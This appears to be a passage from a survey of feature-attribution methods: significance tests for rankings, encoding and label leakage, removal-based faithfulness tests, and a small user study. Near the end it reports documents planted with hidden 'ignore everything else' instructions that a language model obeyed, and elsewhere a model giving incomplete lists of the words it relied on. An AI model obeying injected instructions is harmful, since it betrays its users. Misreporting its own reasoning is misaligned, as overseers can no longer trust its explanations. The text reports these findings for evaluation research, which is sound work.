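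Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the observed order is likely to match the order of the exact scores. An ordinary test of the top item would be too lenient, because an item can come first partly through luck. Their test accounts for the item having the highest observed score. It compares this item with all lower ones, repeats this for each next item, and stops at the first rank that fails. A variant tests only whether the top k items are the right set, in any order.

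Suppose three items have estimated scores of 3.0, 2.6 and 1.0 bits, each with a standard error of 0.2. The difference between the first two has a p-value of 0.16, so even the first rank isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But both scores are far enough above 1.0 to identify these items as the top two. An explanation could then list them together without ranking one above the other.

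If the test fails, the analyst can draw more samples, but repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds produces too many false positives. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore developed sampling algorithms that keep the chance of an error below a chosen limit. No amount of sampling can separate two items with equal scores, such as "Las" and "Vegas" under conditional averaging. The theory assumes independent errors, and some versions of SHAP violate this assumption. In the researchers' experiments, the tests were still valid and somewhat conservative.

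### Weight of evidence as a measure of stability

Conti and colleagues measure how consistently a tool selects the same items. They run it many times on one input, average the scores and take the items with the highest averages as the reference set. The hypothesis is that these items are the relevant ones, and the evidence is the share of runs that select exactly this set. They assume beforehand that each item is equally likely to be relevant or not, so a set of k items has a prior probability of 1/2ᵏ. The weight of evidence is the log-odds of the observed share minus the prior log-odds.

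For a set of two items, the prior odds are 1 to 3, or −1.6 bits. If 45 of 50 runs select the set, the observed odds are 9 to 1, or 3.2 bits, and the weight of evidence is 4.8 bits. The weight is infinite if all 50 runs select the set and minus infinity if none do.

The researchers applied this measure to 50 inputs from each of four datasets, selecting the fewest items that made up 80% of the total score:

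| Dataset | LIME: same set in every run | SHAP: same set in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5 of 50 inputs | 50 of 50 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 25 |
| Mobile phone prices | 0 | 41 |
| Customer churn | 5 | 50 |

SHAP was much more consistent on all four. For five of the inputs in the mobile phone data, no run of LIME selected the set that came from averaging its runs. Using more random variations made LIME's selections more consistent on the diabetes data.

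The measure makes it hard to compare lists of different lengths. If half of the runs select the reference set, the weight is 1.6 bits for a set of two items but 5.0 bits for a set of five, only because the prior for the larger set is lower. The share of runs that select the reference set is easier to interpret and stays finite when every run selects that set.

A consistent selection can also differ from what a reader expects. Conti and colleagues used sex and ticket class as the reference set for Titanic passengers because historical analyses identify these as the main influences on survival. When they explained a random forest's predictions for 50 passengers, SHAP selected exactly this pair in every run for 23 passengers and in no run for the other 27. Its selections for those 27 may still be correct, because an input such as age can affect the forest's prediction more than sex or class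 does for some passengers.

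## Selections that give away the prediction

The method that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is probable and hair colour otherwise reveals the diagnosis through its choice of item. The height or hair colour itself is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the method violates premise 5, that a reader learns from the values shown why the classifier made the prediction.

### A definition of encoding

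Puli and colleagues call such a selection encoding and define it as a conditional dependence. Let v be a set of items, a their values, and Eᵥ an indicator that equals 1 when the method shows exactly the set v. The selection encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability:

p(y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ p(y | xᵥ = a)

The right side is the class probability given only the items' values, while the left side is also conditioned on the method having chosen those items. When the goal is to explain a classifier rather than the data, y is a label drawn at random according to the classifier's probabilities.

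If half of all patients have pneumonia and height is unrelated to the disease, learning that a patient is 175 cm tall leaves the probability of pneumonia at 0.5. But if 90% of the patients whose explanation shows height have pneumonia, learning that height was selected raises the probability to 0.9, so the selection encodes information about the label. A method that always selects the same inputs cannot encode the label, because its selection never varies. Selecting inputs by coin flip doesn't encode it either, because the coin is unrelated to the label.

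Puli and colleagues show that three patterns from earlier research fit the definition:

- *Position-based encoding* uses the place of an item as a code for the class, as in the pneumonia example.
- *Prediction-based encoding* shows the item that by itself most favours the predicted class. In "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", it might show "terrible", which describes the day. The same word could appear in a favourable review of a film seen on a bad day, so its presence is weaker evidence than the fact that the method picked it.
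- *Marginal encoding* hides an item that determines which other items matter. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of dying. An explanation that shows only the relevant scan hides the reason for choosing it.

If the scores measure each input's evidence on its own, prediction-based encoding is a top-k list with k = 1. An ordinary ranking can therefore encode the prediction even if no one designed it to.

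### Ten digits from one pixel

A selector can also learn during training to encode the prediction in its choice of inputs. This happens in L2X, which trains its selector and predictor together. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) applied L2X to images of handwritten digits and let the selector keep one pixel per image. The predictor still classified the digits with 96% accuracy.

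One pixel contains far too little information to identify a handwritten digit. The selector, however, reads the whole image and can work out the digit. It then keeps a pixel whose position encodes that digit, and the predictor learns which position stands for which digit. The image has 784 pixels, more than enough to give each of the ten digits its own position. Joint training allows this because it rewards only the final log-probability, which rises equally whether the information comes from a pixel's value or its position.

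Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding the prediction in the choice of items is the best solution for a broad class of jointly trained methods. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many items as classes, a method that is penalized for each item it selects will select at most one. Larger selections can also convey how certain the prediction is. For example, there are about 16 billion ways to choose four of 784 pixels, and the predictor can assign different class probabilities to each.

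A blank can also carry information. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, imagine a model in which people buy ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can blank out the temperature on warm days and show it on cold ones. The predictor then treats a blank as "warm" and loses no accuracy, but the explanations for warm days omit the only input that matters. They call such an input a switch feature, because only the range it falls in affects the outcome. They prove that the usual training objective rewards hiding it, both for any number of classes and when the output is a quantity.

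They tested this on simulated data in which the sign of one input, the switch, determines which of two formulas generates the label. The sign is positive half of the time, so the theory predicts that a jointly trained pair can omit the switch in at least half of all cases. L2X identified the switch as important in about 58% of cases, and INVASE, a similar method that chooses the number of inputs itself, did so in about 51%. The theorem proves only that such a code exists, not that training will find it, but INVASE came very close to the predicted rate.

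There are two ways to stop the predictor from learning to read the prediction from the selector's choices. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, trains the predictor only on inputs with randomly chosen items blanked out, so it cannot learn what the selector's choices mean. REAL-X identified the switch every time. Hide&Seek keeps joint training but fills the gaps with random values instead of a fixed blank. If these values come from the conditional distribution given the items shown, the filled-in input looks real and the predictor cannot tell which items are missing. In practice, Hide&Seek draws each value from that item's overall distribution, which could leave combinations that reveal the replaced items. Its predictor apparently didn't learn to detect them, since the method identified the switch more than 99% of the time even when every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.9.

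Stopping selections from giving away the prediction doesn't guarantee that they're good. In one test on real credit records with simulated labels and no switch feature, INVASE found all the relevant inputs and no irrelevant ones, while Hide&Seek typically found 67% of the relevant inputs.

### Three bits and a limit of one

One can detect a code by measuring how well the selected values alone predict the label. Jethani and colleagues do this with EVAL-X, a model trained on randomly blanked inputs to estimate p(y | xᵥ) for any set of items. A selection's score is the average log-probability that EVAL-X gives to the label. The one-pixel selections should score badly because EVAL-X was not trained on the selector's choices and can use only the pixel's value and what that value normally implies at its position.

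Puli and colleagues demonstrate a weakness of EVAL-X with three independent fair bits, a, b and c. With probability 0.9, the label equals a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. Suppose a method may show only one bit, and it shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0.

When the reader sees a = 1, the value alone gives a probability of 0.7 for label 1, because c points to a half of the time (0.9) and to b the other half (0.5 on average). The fact that the method chose a reveals that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. The selection therefore encodes. Its EVAL-X score, in natural units, is:

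0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

Always showing c doesn't encode, but c alone leaves the probability at 0.5, so the score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The encoding selection also beats other honest choices:

| Bits shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| c and the bit it points to | No | −0.33 |
| Only the bit that c points to | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 |

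When the number of items is not limited, achieving the best possible score rules out encoding. A selection falls short of that score by the average divergence between p(y|x), the class probabilities given the full input, and p(y|xᵥ), the class probabilities given only the values shown. This divergence is zero only if the two agree for essentially every input. In that case, the values shown already contain all the information the full input has about the label. The method chose the items by looking at that same input, so knowing which ones it chose adds nothing.

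No selection limited to one bit can reach −0.33. The theorem does not determine the order of selections that score below this value. Here, the encoding selection scores highest among those that show one bit.

Shapley values lead to the same selection. For a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the values for the log-probability of label 1 are 0.71 bits for a, 0.47 for c and −0.33 for b. If b is 1 instead, they are 0.65 for a, 0.22 for b and −0.02 for c. By symmetry, the bit that c points to always ranks first, so a top-1 list encodes even though every score is exact. A top-2 list does not encode, because it shows c and the bit c points to when a and b differ, and a and b when they are equal, in which case c makes no difference.

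REAL-X has the same problem when it is limited to showing one item. Puli and colleagues simulated this example with two irrelevant bits added, and REAL-X's selections matched the encoding one on at least 80% of inputs. Training the predictor separately prevents the selector and predictor from learning a shared code, but the selector's choice of what to show can still depend on a hidden item.

### A penalty for encoding

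STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues propose as a stricter test, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average information that Eᵥ gives about y once the values are known)

The penalty is zero exactly when the selection doesn't encode. In the three-bit example, the information is 0.10 natural units. With α = 20, the value used in the experiments, the penalty lowers the encoding selection's score from −0.44 to about −2.5, far below the score for always showing c.

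A selection that doesn't encode can never score lower than a prediction based only on how common each class is, which scores −0.69 for two equally common classes. A score below this threshold is therefore a sign of encoding.

Puli and colleagues tested the threshold on images made of four patches, in which a colour determines whether the upper or the lower of two animal photographs sets the label "cat" or "dog":

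| Patches shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant photograph | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant photograph | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that most favours the predicted class | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position stands for the class | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks two of the encoding selections above the fixed photograph, while STRIPE-X puts all three below −0.69. REAL-X, limited to one patch, showed only the relevant photograph for every image in the dataset.

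However, the margin for that selection is small. How large α has to be depends on how strongly a selection encodes the prediction, so no fixed value detects every weak encoding. A very large α also magnifies errors in estimating the penalty, which can lead to rejecting a selection that doesn't encode the prediction.

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations written by a language model. They gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film. Each review ended with either an instruction to swap the adjectives or a sentence that left them as they were. They asked the model for the sentiment and the words that mattered, and told it to include every word on which it had based its selection.

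The explanations scored −2.78. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence. For one review it listed only "hollow", then switched to "resplendent" when the ending reversed the adjectives. Someone reading these lists would conclude that only the adjectives matter. The experiment shows that asking for a complete list is not enough to get one, but it used one model from 2024 and artificial reviews, so it doesn't show how often language models give incomplete lists for ordinary text.

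Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, also treat misleading selections as a problem of extra information. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a selection to leak no extra information.

### Lists that hide the opposing evidence

A list of selected inputs can mislead even a reader who considers only their values and ignores how the method chose them. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes a hospital note containing the words "denies chest pain". Given the full note, the patient's probability of readmission might be 55%. A ranking by support for readmission would put "denies" near the bottom, so the list could omit it, and the probability might then appear to be 80%.

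Label leakage occurs when the selected inputs alone make a class look more likely than the full input does. It affects any method that scores items for one chosen class, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. The spam email with "free", "prize" and "meeting" has a spam probability of 0.81, but "free" and "prize" alone give 0.96 because the selection omits "meeting", which counts against spam.

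The problem is worst when the method explains the true label, which an analyst may know after the event. Suppose the probability of an outcome is (x₁ + x₂)/2, where x₂ is always 0.5 and x₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If x₁ is 0.2, the probability is 0.35. If the outcome happens, a method that leaves out evidence against the true label shows only x₂, and the probability appears to be 0.5. If the outcome doesn't happen, the method shows x₁, which gives the correct probability of 0.35. Jethani and colleagues prove that such a selection can predict the label better on average than all the inputs can.

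Explaining the predicted class instead removes this average advantage, because the prediction depends only on the input, and processing the input cannot add information about the label. But the list can still make the predicted class look too certain in individual cases, as it does for the spam email.

The proposed remedy scores items by how well they reproduce all the class probabilities. SHAP-KL computes Shapley values for the divergence between the probabilities with and without the hidden items, so a set that makes the class look too certain loses value. This doesn't always change which items rank highest. In the spam email, "free" gets 0.62 bits, "prize" 0.42 and "meeting" −0.52, so the top two words are the same as before and still give a spam probability of 0.96. Showing only "free" would give 0.84, much closer to the filter's 0.81, so a shorter list is the better correction here.

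Results on medical data are also mixed. Jethani and colleagues compared ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. They measured how well the top-ranked items predicted the true label, varying the number of items. Some of the methods consider all class probabilities. When the rest explained the predicted class, the methods that consider all classes came first on the heart recordings and photographs, but LIME and a version of SHAP came first on the notes. The lead was larger than the statistical uncertainty only on the photographs.

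Ranking by one class is still appropriate when the question is about that class. For example, a chemist looking for new antibiotics may want to know which parts of each molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing. But it is misleading to read such a list as a balanced summary of the evidence.

### Readers who know the selection rule

One could reply that a reader who knows how a method chooses its items can take that into account. In the three-bit example, a reader who knows the rule sees a, infers that c is 1, and arrives at 0.9, the same probability as from the full input.

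Guo and Spiess (2026) analyse this reply in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* using two idealised readers. A "sophisticated" reader takes account of the rule for choosing which values to show, while a "naive" reader uses only the values shown. Suppose X₁ is 0 or 1, X₂ is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. An algorithm shows X₁ if the sum is odd and X₂ if it is even. The sophisticated reader can always work out the hidden number. The naive reader guesses its average, with a mean squared error of 10.25. Always showing X₂ would reduce that error to 0.25. A rule designed for one kind of reader can therefore be very bad for the other, and replacing 9 with a larger odd number can make the difference in the naive reader's error arbitrarily large.

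The best rule for sophisticated readers is also hard to find. Guo and Spiess prove that the problem is NP-hard even with binary items and a limit of one, because it contains the problem of dividing points into two clusters. For naive readers and a fixed limit, an algorithm can try every permitted set of items for each input.

They then simulated both readers on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. The readers had to estimate a home's price and its other characteristics from a few highlighted ones, and the error was scaled so that a reader who saw nothing would score 1. With up to three characteristics chosen for each home, the naive reader's error was 0.249 and the sophisticated reader's was 0.264. On artificial homes generated from the statistical model that both readers used, knowing the rule did help, lowering the error from 0.271 to 0.229. The sophisticated reader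 probably did worse on the real homes because inferring hidden values from a choice requires an accurate model of how the values occur together, and the model did not fit those homes well enough. Both readers were computer models, so the experiment doesn't show which of them people resemble.

The naive reader's results look like label leakage. Ten highlighted characteristics gave an error of 0.160, while showing all 43 except the price gave 0.236. Guo and Spiess attribute this to noise from weakly related characteristics. But the algorithm knew the price when it chose what to highlight, so it could leave out characteristics that suggested a wrong price. This probably accounts for at least part of the improvement, and a system that doesn't know the price could not reproduce that part.

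Knowing the rule helps even less with an ordinary top-k list. Someone who sees "free" and "prize" at the top can infer that every other word scored lower, but not whether the others subtract 2 bits or only a tenth of a bit. Printing two probabilities beside the list would help more, one from the full input and one from the listed values alone. These are 0.81 and 0.96 for the spam email, and 0.9 and 0.7 for the three bits. The reader can tell from either difference that something outside the list matters. If the two probabilities agree for every input, the selection has the best possible EVAL-X score and therefore cannot encode. But this check requires a model that gives sensible probabilities when items are missing, which few classifiers do without extra training.

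## Testing whether a ranking is right

Nobody knows the correct ranking of a neural network's inputs, so researchers check what a ranking implies. If the top items matter most, removing them should lower the class probability more than removing other items would. Most tests of rankings extend a simpler one, which compares the probability from the listed items alone with the probability from the full input.

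### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018), which introduced a method of the same name for explaining image classifiers, defines two such tests. Deletion, which Kim and colleagues used to test input marginalization, removes the items in order, starting with the highest ranked, and records the class probability after each step. Insertion starts with everything removed and restores the items in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the resulting probability curve. A good ranking has a small deletion area, because the probability falls early, and a large insertion area, because it rises early.

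Suppose that the spam email with "free", "prize" and "meeting" also contains "winner", which is three times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Naive Bayes now gives a spam probability of 0.93. Removing the words in order of their signed scores, and treating each removed word as unknown, gives this deletion curve:

| Words removed | Odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 0.93 |
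| "free" | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| "free", "prize" | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| "free", "prize", "winner" | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| All four | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, and the area is 0.42. The curve rises at the end because "meeting" was evidence against spam. If we rank by absolute size instead, "meeting" comes second and the area grows to 0.71. The scores are additive here, so no other order can have an area below 0.42.

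The area also depends on things other than the ranking. A curve that starts at 0.6 will usually have a smaller area than one that starts at 0.99, even if both rankings are equally good. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares two sets of images only within groups of detections with similar starting confidence. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test also favours explanations that pick out a few sharply defined regions, while the insertion test favours more spread-out ones.

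Two related measures treat the top items as a group. Comprehensiveness is the drop in class probability when the top items are missing, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top items remain. A list scores well when comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is low. For "free" and "prize", comprehensiveness is 0.93 − 0.29 = 0.64 and sufficiency is 0.93 − 0.96 = −0.03. Sufficiency is negative because the list omits "meeting", a word that lowers the probability, so label leakage improves a list's score on this measure.

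*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, measures both a ranking's faithfulness to the classifier and its agreement with the words that human annotators marked as reasons for the label. The two can conflict when a classifier relies on an irrelevant word, such as a film director's name. A faithful ranking should put that word near the top, though no annotator would mark it.

### Predicting the effect of random removals

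Deletion tests only the order of the items. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, also test the sizes of the scores. They study language models that answer from supplied documents, and their items are mostly sentences. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes four steps:

1. Remove a random subset of the sentences.
2. Add up the scores of the sentences that remain.
3. Record how probable the model's original response is with only those sentences.
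4. Repeat this for many subsets and compute the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities.

The word scores of naive Bayes would have a correlation of 1, because they add up to the log-odds. For the filter that flags "lottery" or "jackpot", the two Shapley values of 0.21 bits add up to stronger evidence when both words are present than when only one is, even though one is enough to trigger the filter. This lowers the correlation to 0.82 over the four possible subsets. The removal scores are both zero, so they predict the same outcome for every subset and the correlation is undefined.

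Cohen-Wang and colleagues also measure how much the response's log-probability drops when the k highest-scoring sentences are removed, often written Drop@k. Their method, ContextCite, removes random subsets of sentences and fits a linear model to the log-odds of the response, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

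### The circularity objection

When k is 1, Drop@k is the removal score of the first-ranked sentence. Ranking by removal scores puts the largest one first, so no other method can do better, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an "oracle" for this case. ContextCite has a similar advantage on the LDS because it fits its scores to the same kind of random removals that the LDS uses. Input marginalization likewise won only when the test replaced words the way the method did. The method in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) goes furthest by directly optimising the insertion and deletion areas.

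Removal tests are the right evidence for someone who wants to know what removing the top items would do. But they can't establish that "relies on" should mean the effect of removal, and they are biased against methods that define reliance differently. Removal scores also aren't guaranteed an advantage on these tests when more than one sentence is removed (k > 1), because they miss sentences that duplicate each other.

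The circular part of a result can sometimes be separated from the rest. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks image patches and words together for models that reason about pictures. Its method, VTRACE, masks all the patches, all the words or both, and uses the drop in the response's likelihood to set the balance between image and text. The main tests also measure likelihood as inputs are deleted or inserted, so they are partly circular. But the balancing step multiplies every patch's score by the same factor, which can't change the order of the patches. Circularity therefore can't explain VTRACE's lead when the researchers ranked and deleted only patches, where it still had the smallest deletion area on the MMStar benchmark, 0.352 against 0.384 for the next best method.

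Another check is whether the scores add up to the change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to be complete pass this check automatically. The check also reveals little about whether the order is right. Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients failed it badly on OLMoE, yet its rankings beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the error correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22). Beating a random order is an easy test, though, and 22% of the rankings failed it under insertion.

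### Context attribution when the model already knows the answer

Trinh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring supplied passages on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B:

- *ContextCite* fits a linear model to random removals.
- *AttriBoT* approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time.
- *TracLLM* repeatedly halves the context and keeps the most promising parts, judged by their effect when removed or when shown alone.
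- *TokenShapley* compares the model's internal representations of the answer with those of the passages.

The researchers measured Drop@k and LDS on two question-answering datasets, TyDi QA and HotpotQA, and on news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail. To control what a model already knew, they also built a dataset of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question comes with six passages, three from a collection they then used to fine-tune the models and three from a collection they held back. When the models answered without seeing any passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42% to 77% for Llama 3 8B and from 54% to 97% for Qwen3 8B, so the models had learned something relevant.

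On this dataset, the researchers used a measure called the attribution preservation score (APS), which has two parts. One is based on accuracy, and combines how much of the passages' benefit the top k recover alone with how much is lost without them. The other is the agreement between a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning. For Qwen3 8B, the results were:

| Method | Drop@1, HotpotQA | LDS, HotpotQA | APS, k = 1 | APS, k = 3 |
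|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 45.2 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| TokenShapley | 3.5 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| AttriBoT | 92.2 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| TracLLM | 88.7 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Trinh and colleagues report that Drop@k and LDS order the methods similarly. In their results, TokenShapley comes last on both metrics, but the top method differs. For Qwen3 8B, AttriBoT had the highest Drop@1 and ContextCite the highest LDS on all three datasets, as expected from the circularity objection. Using APS changes the order much more. TracLLM comes first at k = 1, and TokenShapley moves from last place to first at k = 3.

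But the circular advantage did not always appear. For Llama 3 8B on TyDi QA, ContextCite had a Drop@1 of 64.2 and AttriBoT had 38.9. No method can beat exact removal scores on Drop@1, so AttriBoT's approximation of them was apparently poor there.

Two reasons count against treating APS as the better measure. It comes from a different dataset, so the different questions may explain some of the change in order. The accuracy figures may also rest on very few answers. For three of the four methods on Llama 3 8B, every share of the benefit recovered or lost is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that the passages added only about eight correct answers.

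The agreement part of APS is also open to dispute, because low agreement shows that the scores are a poor guide to which passages support an answer, but doesn't show that they measure the model's reliance on those passages wrongly. Across models and methods, agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. But a model that has learned the fact relies less on the passage, so a ranking of what the model relies on should change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call identifying the passages that support an answer "corroborative" attribution, and identifying those the model relies on "contributive" attribution.

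Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to tell which passages the model had learned in training. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An image with half its pixels missing is unlike anything in most training data, so the class probability may fall because information was lost or because the input is unfamiliar. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the stand-ins for missing pixels that remove the most information also make the image unfamiliar fastest, and that filling the gaps with realistic content did not solve the problem. Insertion starts from the unfamiliar input, so it favours rankings that make the image look normal again in a few steps.

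*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced an early test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It replaces the top-ranked pixels in every image of the dataset, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier has seen images with replaced pixels in training, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than the unfamiliarity of the altered images. The researchers repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed, to reduce the effect of chance variation.

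All this training takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, which meant training a model 120 times. That was too much for ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images.

ROAR also tests a new classifier instead of the one the ranking explains. If a spam filter relies only on "Las", a correct ranking puts that word first, but a filter retrained without it can use "Vegas" and lose no accuracy. ROAR would therefore count the correct ranking as a failure. The 2018 paper acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained classifier can also use the positions of the missing pixels as cues, so the gaps can give information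 away much as an encoding selection does.

Hase, Xie and Bansal gave a different account of the problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They argue that, for a single trained model, there is no doubt that the probability fell because someone replaced the items, but the model never learned in training how to respond to the gap. Suppose a classifier has learned the sentiment of single words, and a test replaces a word with a blank that never appeared in training. The output for the blank then depends largely on the random starting weights and the designer's settings. The resulting score doesn't reflect what the model learned from data, although readers expect it to.

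Their remedy is to include texts with gaps in the original training. Each batch contains every text twice, once in full and once with only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. Unlike ROAR, the method can test the explanation of a single prediction by the model actually in use. But it can't be used on a model that someone else has trained without gaps.

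Hase and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the words to report, allowing each about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. One was random search, which tries random selections and keeps the one with the best test score. Another was their own Parallel Local Search, which starts from ten random selections, makes small changes and keeps those that improve the score. These are the comprehensiveness results, in percentage points, for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages:

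| Method | Ordinary training | Training with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Parallel Local Search | 72.8 | 47.8 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search across datasets and measures. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, but its rankings could still be better than chance. Random search computes the test score of each selection it tries and reports the best, so the same score both selects and evaluates its result. The comparison shows that sorting inputs by score is a poor way to optimise these measures, but not that the winning selections are better explanations.

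The difference between the columns matters more for testing, because it shows that much of an explanation's apparent quality can come from how an ordinary model happens to respond to unfamiliar inputs. Training with gaps lowered the comprehensiveness of random search by 24 points on BoolQ, although the task was the same.

Later tests are meant to avoid the drawbacks of both answers, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes the main ones. The ROAD paper showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Its test fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining the classifier. F-Fidelity and GOAR also aim to make such tests robust to unfamiliar inputs. The 2026 paper generates a new version of the input without the attributed content, and deletes an equal amount of randomly chosen content as a control. The newer tests also have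 biases. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry explanations.

### Tests with known answers

Logistic regression and naive Bayes do have known rankings, given by their log-odds terms. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared these terms with the scores from LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces an item's value with values from other cases and averages the change. They ignored signs and measured the rank correlation with the true terms, averaged over 20 datasets:

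| Method | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Local permutation importance | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The simplest method did best, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. The order of the methods also depended on how they measured similarity. LIME came first when they compared the sizes of the scores instead of the ranks.

Rescaling the data changed the results even more. The main experiments shifted each numerical input so that its average was zero. When the researchers instead rescaled inputs to a fixed range, LIME's correlation for logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15 and permutation importance's fell from 0.55 to 0.17, while SHAP's barely changed. Part of the reason is probably that the terms of logistic regression compare each input with zero, which is the average on the first scale but the lowest value on the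 second. Permutation importance compares each input with the average on both scales, so here too a low correlation needn't mean an error.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues present the test as a sanity check, since a tool that fails on simple models is unlikely to succeed on complex ones. Passing is weaker evidence that a tool works than failing is that it doesn't, because a test on additive models can't detect errors that arise when items duplicate or depend on one another.

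Planting a known cause in a real input lets researchers test rankings on complex models as well as simple ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted hidden instructions into documents, such as a command to ignore everything else, and examined the cases where the language model obeyed. Their method, ContextCite, ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can find a single dominant cause, but much weaker evidence that it gets the second and third places right in an ordinary ranking.

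### Do ranked lists help people?

A ranking can pass all these tests and still be useless to a reader. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* includes a study of how people use weights of evidence. The researchers invited ten machine-learning practitioners, chosen at random from 41 survey respondents. Their experience ranged from one to 20 years, but they rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at an average of 0.9 out of 7.

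Each participant completed a roughly 40-minute tutorial and then answered questions about a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features. They thought aloud as they worked. Sessions lasted 1.7 hours on average. In the first part, participants could view the weights of single features or of groups. In the second, they could see all the evidence at once or rule out categories in stages.

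Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. They still answered the later questions that depended on the priors, perhaps because the tool also displayed the class probabilities. Seven answered the second part correctly with the staged explanations. Two gave wrong answers because they thought a negative weight meant the feature itself had a negative value. Participants switched between single features and groups, with no clear preference. Those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give better answers.

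The study shows where trained readers misunderstand the scores, but ten people are too few for statistical analysis. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the weights improved anyone's answers. A controlled trial would randomly assign people to see a prediction alone, with its top-ranked items, or with randomly chosen items, and compare the quality of their decisions. It would need to include wrong predictions, because a persuasive list could make people more likely to accept them.

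Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with a language model as the reader. Llama 3 8B judged whether its own answers to 2,000 questions were correct, given either the whole context or only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest. It separated correct from incorrect answers substantially better with only the top-ranked sentences. The experiment did not test the same number of sentences chosen another way, so some of the benefit may come simply from having less to read.
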